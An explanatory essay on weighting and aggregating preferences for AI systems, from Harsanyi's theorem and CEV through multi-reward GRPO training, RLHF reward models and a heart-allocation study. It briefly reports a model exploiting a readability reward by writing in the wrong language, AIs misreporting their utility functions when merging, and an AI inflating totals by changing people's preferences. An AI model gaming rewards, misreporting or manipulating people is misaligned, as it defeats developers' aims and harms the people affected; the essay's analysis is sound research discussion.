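The 2013 LessWrong post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the Weak Pareto version of Harsanyi's theorem to an AI that follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Eliezer Yudkowsky's idea that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. The post concludes that, unless the AI maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, there is some choice in which it is willing to take an option that everyone likes less than the alternative.

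A commenter replied that a possible bad choice may be an unlikely one. The author answered that developers would want to remove the fault anyway, by adding a rule that the AI does whatever everyone prefers. But the AI would then violate the expected utility axioms. The trustee's product rule V, which multiplies Ann's and Bob's utilities for each outcome, shows how:

| Lottery | Ann | Bob | Expected value of V |
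|---|---|---|---|
| X: 70% A, 30% C | 7 | 30 | 0 |
| Y: 10% B, 90% D | 6 | 4.5 | 27 |
| Z: 5% B, 95% C | 0.3 | 97.25 | 13.5 |

Suppose an AI follows V except when Ann and Bob agree. It prefers X to Y because they both do. They disagree about the other two pairs, so the AI follows V and prefers Y to Z and Z to X. Its preferences form a cycle, and anyone can use the money pump on it.

The AI also needs to give each person the same weight on every topic. In a commenter's example, a woman values a cure for prostate cancer at 10 and a cure for breast cancer at 15, while a man values them at 100 and 150. Suppose the AI doubles the woman's weight for breast cancer, which mostly affects women, and the man's for prostate cancer. The totals are then 180 for the breast cancer cure and 210 for the prostate cancer cure, so the AI picks the prostate cancer cure even though both people prefer the breast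 cancer cure.

The post gives little guidance on how large the weights should be, concluding only that the AI uses "some set of scalars". Several readers worried about utility monsters, beings who get so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum would give them everything. The author replied that the AI can multiply a monster's utility function by a small number. That works only if whoever sets the weights chooses a small number, since the theorem also allows a large one.

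Which people to count is also a choice. Another commenter pointed out that the argument assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences, and the author added a note saying so. If the AI instead counts whoever exists at the time, with whatever preferences they have then, it can raise the total by creating people who are easy to please or by changing what people want.

The post also rejects adding a term for equality to the AI's function, because people's dislike of risk already favours equal shares and any extra term could lead to a choice everyone rejects. Diamond's and Ngo's objections about fairness raised the same conflict, so this argument won't persuade someone who already doubts that unanimity about lotteries should count.

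### AIs that merge

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, earlier suggested that AIs might adopt a weighted sum of their own accord. Two companies that want to cooperate can trade, but they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other doesn't. If they merge instead, the owners have to keep watching managers whose interests differ from theirs. Two AIs could merge by building a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, then handing over everything they own to it. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it. If this is more efficient than trading, a whole society of AIs might merge into one.

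AIs that can't merge might be able to rewrite themselves instead, so that each maximises the same combined function. Dai thought they might need a trusted third party to check that everyone had done it. The process could stop when only two groups were left, because no third party would remain to check.

This is a reason to adopt a weighted sum, but the parties still have to bargain over the weights. Suppose Ann and Bob are AIs that will get D if they don't merge. Ann refuses any w below 9.17, because the merged AI would then choose C and leave her with 0 instead of 6. Every higher w gives both of them at least as much as D. Ann wants w above 11.25, so that the merged AI chooses A, while Bob wants it lower, so that it chooses B. They can check the new AI's code to see which function it maximises, but the code doesn't reveal whether either of them misreported its own function, which both have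 a reason to do.

Dai's merged AI would average the two original AIs' probabilities as well as their utilities. Unlike a machine whose weights shift with the evidence, it could therefore turn down a bet that both original AIs want.

### Adding up rewards

Developers weight objectives whenever they train a model on more than one reward. A common training method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt. The training program calculates each answer's advantage by adding up the answer's rewards, subtracting the group's average total, and dividing by the standard deviation of the totals. Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

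Suppose two rewards are added with equal weights, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the answers and the second has one of 1. An answer that is one standard deviation better than average on the first reward and one worse on the second has a total 0.9 below average, so training discourages it. A difference of one standard deviation in the second reward counts ten times as much as in the first. Dividing by the standard deviation of the totals doesn't change this, because it scales both contributions by the same factor.

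Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, measure a reward's influence by its correlation with the advantage. If σ1 and σ2 are the standard deviations of two uncorrelated rewards, the first reward's correlation is

σ1 / √(σ1² + σ2²)

In the example, this correlation is 0.10 for the first reward and 0.995 for the second. Ichihara and colleagues propose dividing each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. This is the variance scaling described in the earlier section on normalisation, applied to the model's answers to one prompt instead of the list of outcomes.

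They tested it on translation from English into Japanese. One reward scored accuracy and the other scored how easy the Japanese was to read. The readability scores varied more, at least in the training run whose curves they published. They trained three small language models on test sets from past translation competitions and evaluated them on the 2024 set. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judged how often each trained model's translations were better than those of the same model before training. These are the results for the version of Llama they used:

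| Llama | Accuracy | Readability | Judged better than before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| before training | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50% |
| rewards added, then scaled | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| each reward scaled, then added | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

With ordinary GRPO, the model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English. When it was asked to translate into Chinese, 68.7% of its output wasn't in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training and 5.6% with separate scaling. The other two models also did better at Japanese with separate scaling, by 10.8 and 35.8 percentage points on the judge's measure.

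This is good evidence that accidental weights can ruin a model, but weaker evidence that equal variance gives the right weights. Ichihara and colleagues also repaired the Chinese readability reward by adding a heavy penalty for text in the wrong language. The share of output that wasn't Chinese then fell to 1.2% even with ordinary GRPO, and the judge's scores for the two methods were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. So most of the damage in that task depended on a loophole in one of the rewards. The study also used only automatic judges.

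When two rewards tend to rise and fall together, their total varies more. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that GRPO then gives a smaller advantage to an answer with a given total reward. This reduces the prompt's influence relative to other prompts, without changing the ratio between the rewards.

### What separate scaling decides

Scaling each reward separately removes the differences in their original sizes. This is useful if those differences are arbitrary, but a drawback if a developer chose them to express priorities. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) uses a single scale for all the components of a robot's reward to preserve their relative sizes.

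Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal coefficients can be wrong when one objective matters more than another, as safety may matter more than style, or when one reward is less reliable. Another of their experiments shows a possible effect of equal weighting. One reward scored the quality of an answer and tended to favour long answers, while the other favoured answers close to a reference length. Separate scaling hardly changed the scores of a version of the model Qwen, with quality going from 5.55 to 5.51 and length from 0.42 to 0.44. Ordinary GRPO raised quality to 5.81 and lowered the length score to 0.36. Ichihara and colleagues consider hardly any change the best behaviour when both rewards are important. A developer who cared mainly about quality would prefer the GRPO result, and the rewards alone could not show that this preference was wrong.

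The separate scales also differ from prompt to prompt, so the weights do too. Using different weights for different menus was wasteful for the trustee, and the same thing can happen here. Suppose a model answers two kinds of prompt equally often. On the first kind, accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.1 and readability 0.2. On the second kind, it is the other way round. Consider one possible change to the model's answers on each kind:

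| Prompts | Change in accuracy | Change in readability | Change in scaled total |
|---|---|---|---|
| first kind | +0.10 | −0.15 | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
| second kind | −0.15 | +0.10 | 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 |
| average | −0.025 | −0.025 | |

The scaled total favours both changes, although together they make the model less accurate and less readable. Fixed scales would avoid this. Ichihara and colleagues fixed each reward's mean and standard deviation in advance, using one of the translation sets. The model again didn't exploit the readability reward, though it did slightly worse than with separate scales for each prompt. They conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recalculating it for every group of answers. But they found that these statistics differ between sets of texts, so scales taken from one set may not suit another.

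*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also scales each reward separately before adding them, mainly because adding first loses information. Suppose a model writes two answers, and each is scored on two rewards that can be 0 or 1. If one answer earns both rewards and the other earns neither, ordinary GRPO gives them advantages of 0.71 and −0.71. It gives the same advantages if the better answer earns only one reward and the other still earns neither. With separate scaling, the advantages are twice as large in the first case as in the second.

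Researchers trained models to use software tools, with one reward for calling the right tool correctly and another for following the required format. Averaged over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a modified version of GRPO reached 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, modest improvements on the 30.2% and 76.3% reached with ordinary GRPO.

After scaling the rewards, a developer can still multiply each one by a weight she chooses. *Two is better than one* includes two such weights in its formula, and so do Liu and colleagues. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) calls Liu and colleagues' scaling itself "a form of implicit reward weighting". So the developer still has to choose the n − 1 ratios between the weights, and leaving every weight at 1 is one such choice.

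#### Weights that hardly matter

Even weights that a developer chooses deliberately may not have the effect she expects. Liu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). When they cut the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of answers over the limit on problems from a hard competition changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they cut the weight to 0.25. Their explanation is that short answers are much easier to learn than correct ones, so the model learns to be brief even when the length reward has less weight.

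Changing the length reward worked better than changing its weight. Under separate scaling, accuracy on the same problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7% when the model earned the length reward only for answers that were also correct, but the share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

The new reward is the product of the two old ones, so the total is no longer a weighted sum of correctness and brevity. It can therefore rank one model below another that is worse on both:

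| Model | Correct | Short | Correct and short | Correctness reward + new length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.0 |
| second | 60% | 60% | 20% | 0.8 |

This problem comes from how we listed the objectives, although it looks like the fault that Harsanyi's theorem predicts. A short wrong answer is no use to anyone, so brevity was never an objective in its own right, just as food wasn't for the person who needed both food and water to survive. If we list the objectives as "correct" and "correct and short", the total is an ordinary weighted sum again. Some other problems that seem to come from bad weights also come from a bad list of objectives.

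### One reward model for many people

Developers often have no formula for a good answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developers fit a reward model that predicts which answer people prefer. The usual reward model gives each answer x a single reward r(x) and predicts that x beats y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The Bradley–Terry model treats all the comparisons as if one slightly inconsistent person had made them, even when they came from thousands of people with different tastes.

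According to *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025), this method amounts to the Borda count if nothing else constrains the training. The Borda count is a voting rule that here ranks answers by the share of comparisons they win. The best-fitting rewards predict each answer's actual number of wins, because if they predicted too few for x, raising r(x) would improve the fit. If every answer faces the same mix of opponents, an answer with a higher reward also has a higher predicted share of wins, so the rewards rank the answers in the same order as their win shares.

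Suppose Ann and Bob compare A, B and C in pairs, and always pick the outcome they prefer. Their rankings are opposite, so each outcome wins half its comparisons, and a reward fitted to their pooled comparisons is the same for all three. But both prefer B to a lottery with a 57% chance of A and a 43% chance of C, since B is worth 6 to Ann and 45 to Bob, while the lottery is worth 5.7 and 43. Any weighted sum of their utilities with positive weights would therefore be higher for B than for the lottery. The pooled reward is the same for both, so it isn't such a sum. This applies to language models because a model that can give different answers to the same prompt is a lottery over those answers.

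Dominated outcomes also affect the pooled reward. Adding D, which nobody would choose, pushes C into third place. If Ann and Bob also compare each outcome with D, and we count a tie as half a win, A and B each win 58% of their comparisons, C wins 50% and D wins 33%.

The weights in such a count come from how the developers collect the data. Someone who makes ten times as many comparisons as another person has ten times as many votes, and someone who is never asked has none.

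#### How much average utility can this lose?

Real people don't always pick the answer they prefer, and their mistakes reveal something about the strength of their preferences. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and picks x over y with probability

1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y)))

The larger β is, the more consistently people choose the answer they prefer. Suppose β is 10, and 60% of users get a utility of 0.2 from answer x and 0 from answer y. The other 40% get 0 from x and 1 from y. The first group picks x 88% of the time, and the second group almost always picks y. Overall, users pick x in 53% of comparisons, so a model that maximises the fitted reward gives answer x. But the average utility is only 0.12 for x, compared with 0.4 for y.

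The minority's preference is five times as strong but has less than five times the effect. The majority favours x by 38 percentage points more than an even split, and the minority can't favour y by more than 50. This is because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens out. Gölz and colleagues explain that if the chance of a vote rose in a straight line with utility, the votes would add up to an estimate of total utility, and the method would find the best average.

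Gölz and colleagues define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility available to the average utility the method achieves. In the example the ratio is 0.4 / 0.12, or about 3.3. They prove that if each person makes only one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2, because different populations can produce the same data. For the Borda count, the distortion is at least about β and grows no faster than β².

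In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one, which makes the guarantee much worse. The distortion of the usual method can then grow exponentially with β, and it may have no limit, whatever β is, if the two answers in a pair are not chosen independently.

Nash Learning from Human Feedback keeps the distortion at about β/2 even with that constraint. It treats training as a game between two players, who each choose a lottery over answers and try to produce the answer people prefer when comparing the two. The method then uses the lottery that does best against its strongest opponent. These results show that more data of the same kind wouldn't necessarily fix the problem, but they concern the worst case, so they don't show how much utility any actual model loses.

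The result also depends on an interpersonal comparison, because calculating how far a method falls short of the best average utility requires deciding how Ann's and Bob's utilities compare. Since β is the same for everyone, a person who answers more consistently appears to have stronger preferences. This resembles Edgeworth's proposal to measure pleasure in just-noticeable differences and has the same weakness. Ann may be consistent because she cares a great deal, or because she reads the answers carefully.

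### Averaging the values that people report

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* takes a more open approach, in which anyone can inspect the weights. The researchers asked 26 people from academic communities to compare the overall results of imaginary allocation policies. Each person answered about 40 questions, such as whether 0.7 more years of life per donor heart and fewer deaths on the waiting list would make up for fewer transplants to poorer patients. The researchers used the answers to calculate how much weight each person gave to six objectives.

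Each person's weights were then tested on ten further questions. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80% excluding the questions that people had found too close to call. Three language models that also read people's written explanations did no better, which gives some support to using a weighted sum for each person.

The researchers averaged the weights and trained a policy to maximise the resulting function. Using historical records, they simulated April to December 2019 and compared their policy with current US policy and with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most years of life.

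| Objective | Average weight | Current policy | Most life years | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| life years gained per donor | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| one-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| transplants within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| transplants for patients from poorer areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| transplants for patients who are hard to match | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
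| miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| share of the best possible total | | 66% | 92% | 95% |

The best possible total is what a planner could have achieved if they had known in advance which hearts and patients would arrive. The trained policy is better than the current one on every objective except distance, so any weights that put little value on distance would favour it. The exact weights matter more when we compare the trained policy with the simple rule, which gains slightly more years of life but does less for both groups of disadvantaged patients.

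Before averaging, the researchers had to fix the overall size of each person's list of weights. They could make the weights add up to 1, or make their squares add up to 1, which gives every list the same length when we treat it as a vector. For one person the two rules are equivalent. For an average they aren't, as an example with two people and two objectives shows:

| Rule | First person | Second person | Ratio of the average weights |
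|---|---|---|---|
| weights add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 3 to 1 |
| squares add up to 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 2.4 to 1 |

Suppose a new policy would lose 1 point on the first objective and gain 2.7 on the second. The first rule rejects the policy and the second rule accepts it, although neither person's preferences have changed.

Each rule makes the two people equal in a different respect. If each person's weights add up to 1, going from worst to best on every objective at once is worth the same to both. If the squares of the weights add up to 1, each person gets the same value from their own favourite among the imaginary results in the study's questions, because the researchers chose results whose squared scores also add up to 1. There is no obvious moral reason to prefer either rule. The researchers present the average as maximising total welfare, but it does so only on the scale that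 the chosen rule produces.

The range of each objective has a similar effect. The researchers scaled every objective from 0 to 1 before asking their questions. Suppose the second objective in the example had covered twice the range. Moving from 0 to 1 on it would then be worth twice as much, so the second person's weights would become 0.5 and 1, or 1/3 and 2/3 when they add up to 1. The average weights would be 2/3 and 1/3, which is a ratio of 4 to 1 in the original units instead of 3 to 1. The second person would lose influence because the designers included more extreme possibilities for something she cares about.

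Anyone who objects to the weights in the heart study can see them, change them and check whether the policy changes, whereas a pooled reward model may have no list of weights to dispute. The study's main weakness is its choice of people. It gave its 26 respondents equal weight and everyone else none, so a health authority would need to ask patients, doctors and the public before using the result.

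### Should alignment aim at merged preferences?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should stop treating merged preferences as the goal. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values, and revise them as circumstances change. Some of a person's values may not be comparable, in which case no single utility function describes that person, let alone a group. Adding up what people say they prefer may therefore not reflect what is good for them or what they could accept as justified.

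They also object on practical grounds that maximising everyone's combined preferences is too hard to compute and gives people a reason to misreport what they want. They add that current training treats different kinds of judgement as the same. For example, a person who marks an answer as harmful is applying a particular standard, which doesn't show which answer she prefers overall.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that suit its role. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate and agree on its standards. A medical assistant and a tutor would follow different standards, and neither would have to maximise humanity's preferences.

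A defender of weighted sums can accept much of this. In Harsanyi's theorem, the parties' utility functions can represent raw preferences, considered judgements, or what people would want if they were better informed, as the 2013 post assumed. If people can't compare some options, the extension by Danan and colleagues allows a set of utility functions for each person. The worry about lying applies to negotiation at least as much as to adding utilities, since people who bargain over a standard also gain by exaggerating what they need.

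Agreeing on standards doesn't remove the trade-offs. Suppose doctors, patients and insurers are negotiating how cautious a medical assistant should be. A stricter standard prevents some harmful advice but also withholds some useful advice, so some people gain and others lose. If the negotiators can randomise between standards, and never settle for one when another option would help someone and hurt no one, their choice maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. The weights will reflect their bargaining power unless they agree to set them another way. So a defender of weighted sums can argue that agreement still involves weights and is one way to set them.

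The critics have a good answer to part of this. The weights that fit a single agreement may only describe it, as Wei Dai objected about the trustee, and the system need not calculate with them. A tutor that follows the rule "don't reveal one pupil's marks to another" doesn't have to weigh the first pupil's privacy against the second's curiosity. People can check whether it obeys the rule much more easily than they can check a weighted sum, and they may want the rule to hold even when breaking it would raise that sum.

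A defender of weighted sums can treat such rules as limits on the available options and use the sum to choose among those that remain. In the tutor's case, few options may remain. For donor hearts, many do, because rules against discrimination or waste still permit many policies, and a single policy has to serve every patient on the list. The case against merging preferences is therefore strongest for general-purpose systems, where each user can have their own system, and weakest where one decision binds everyone.
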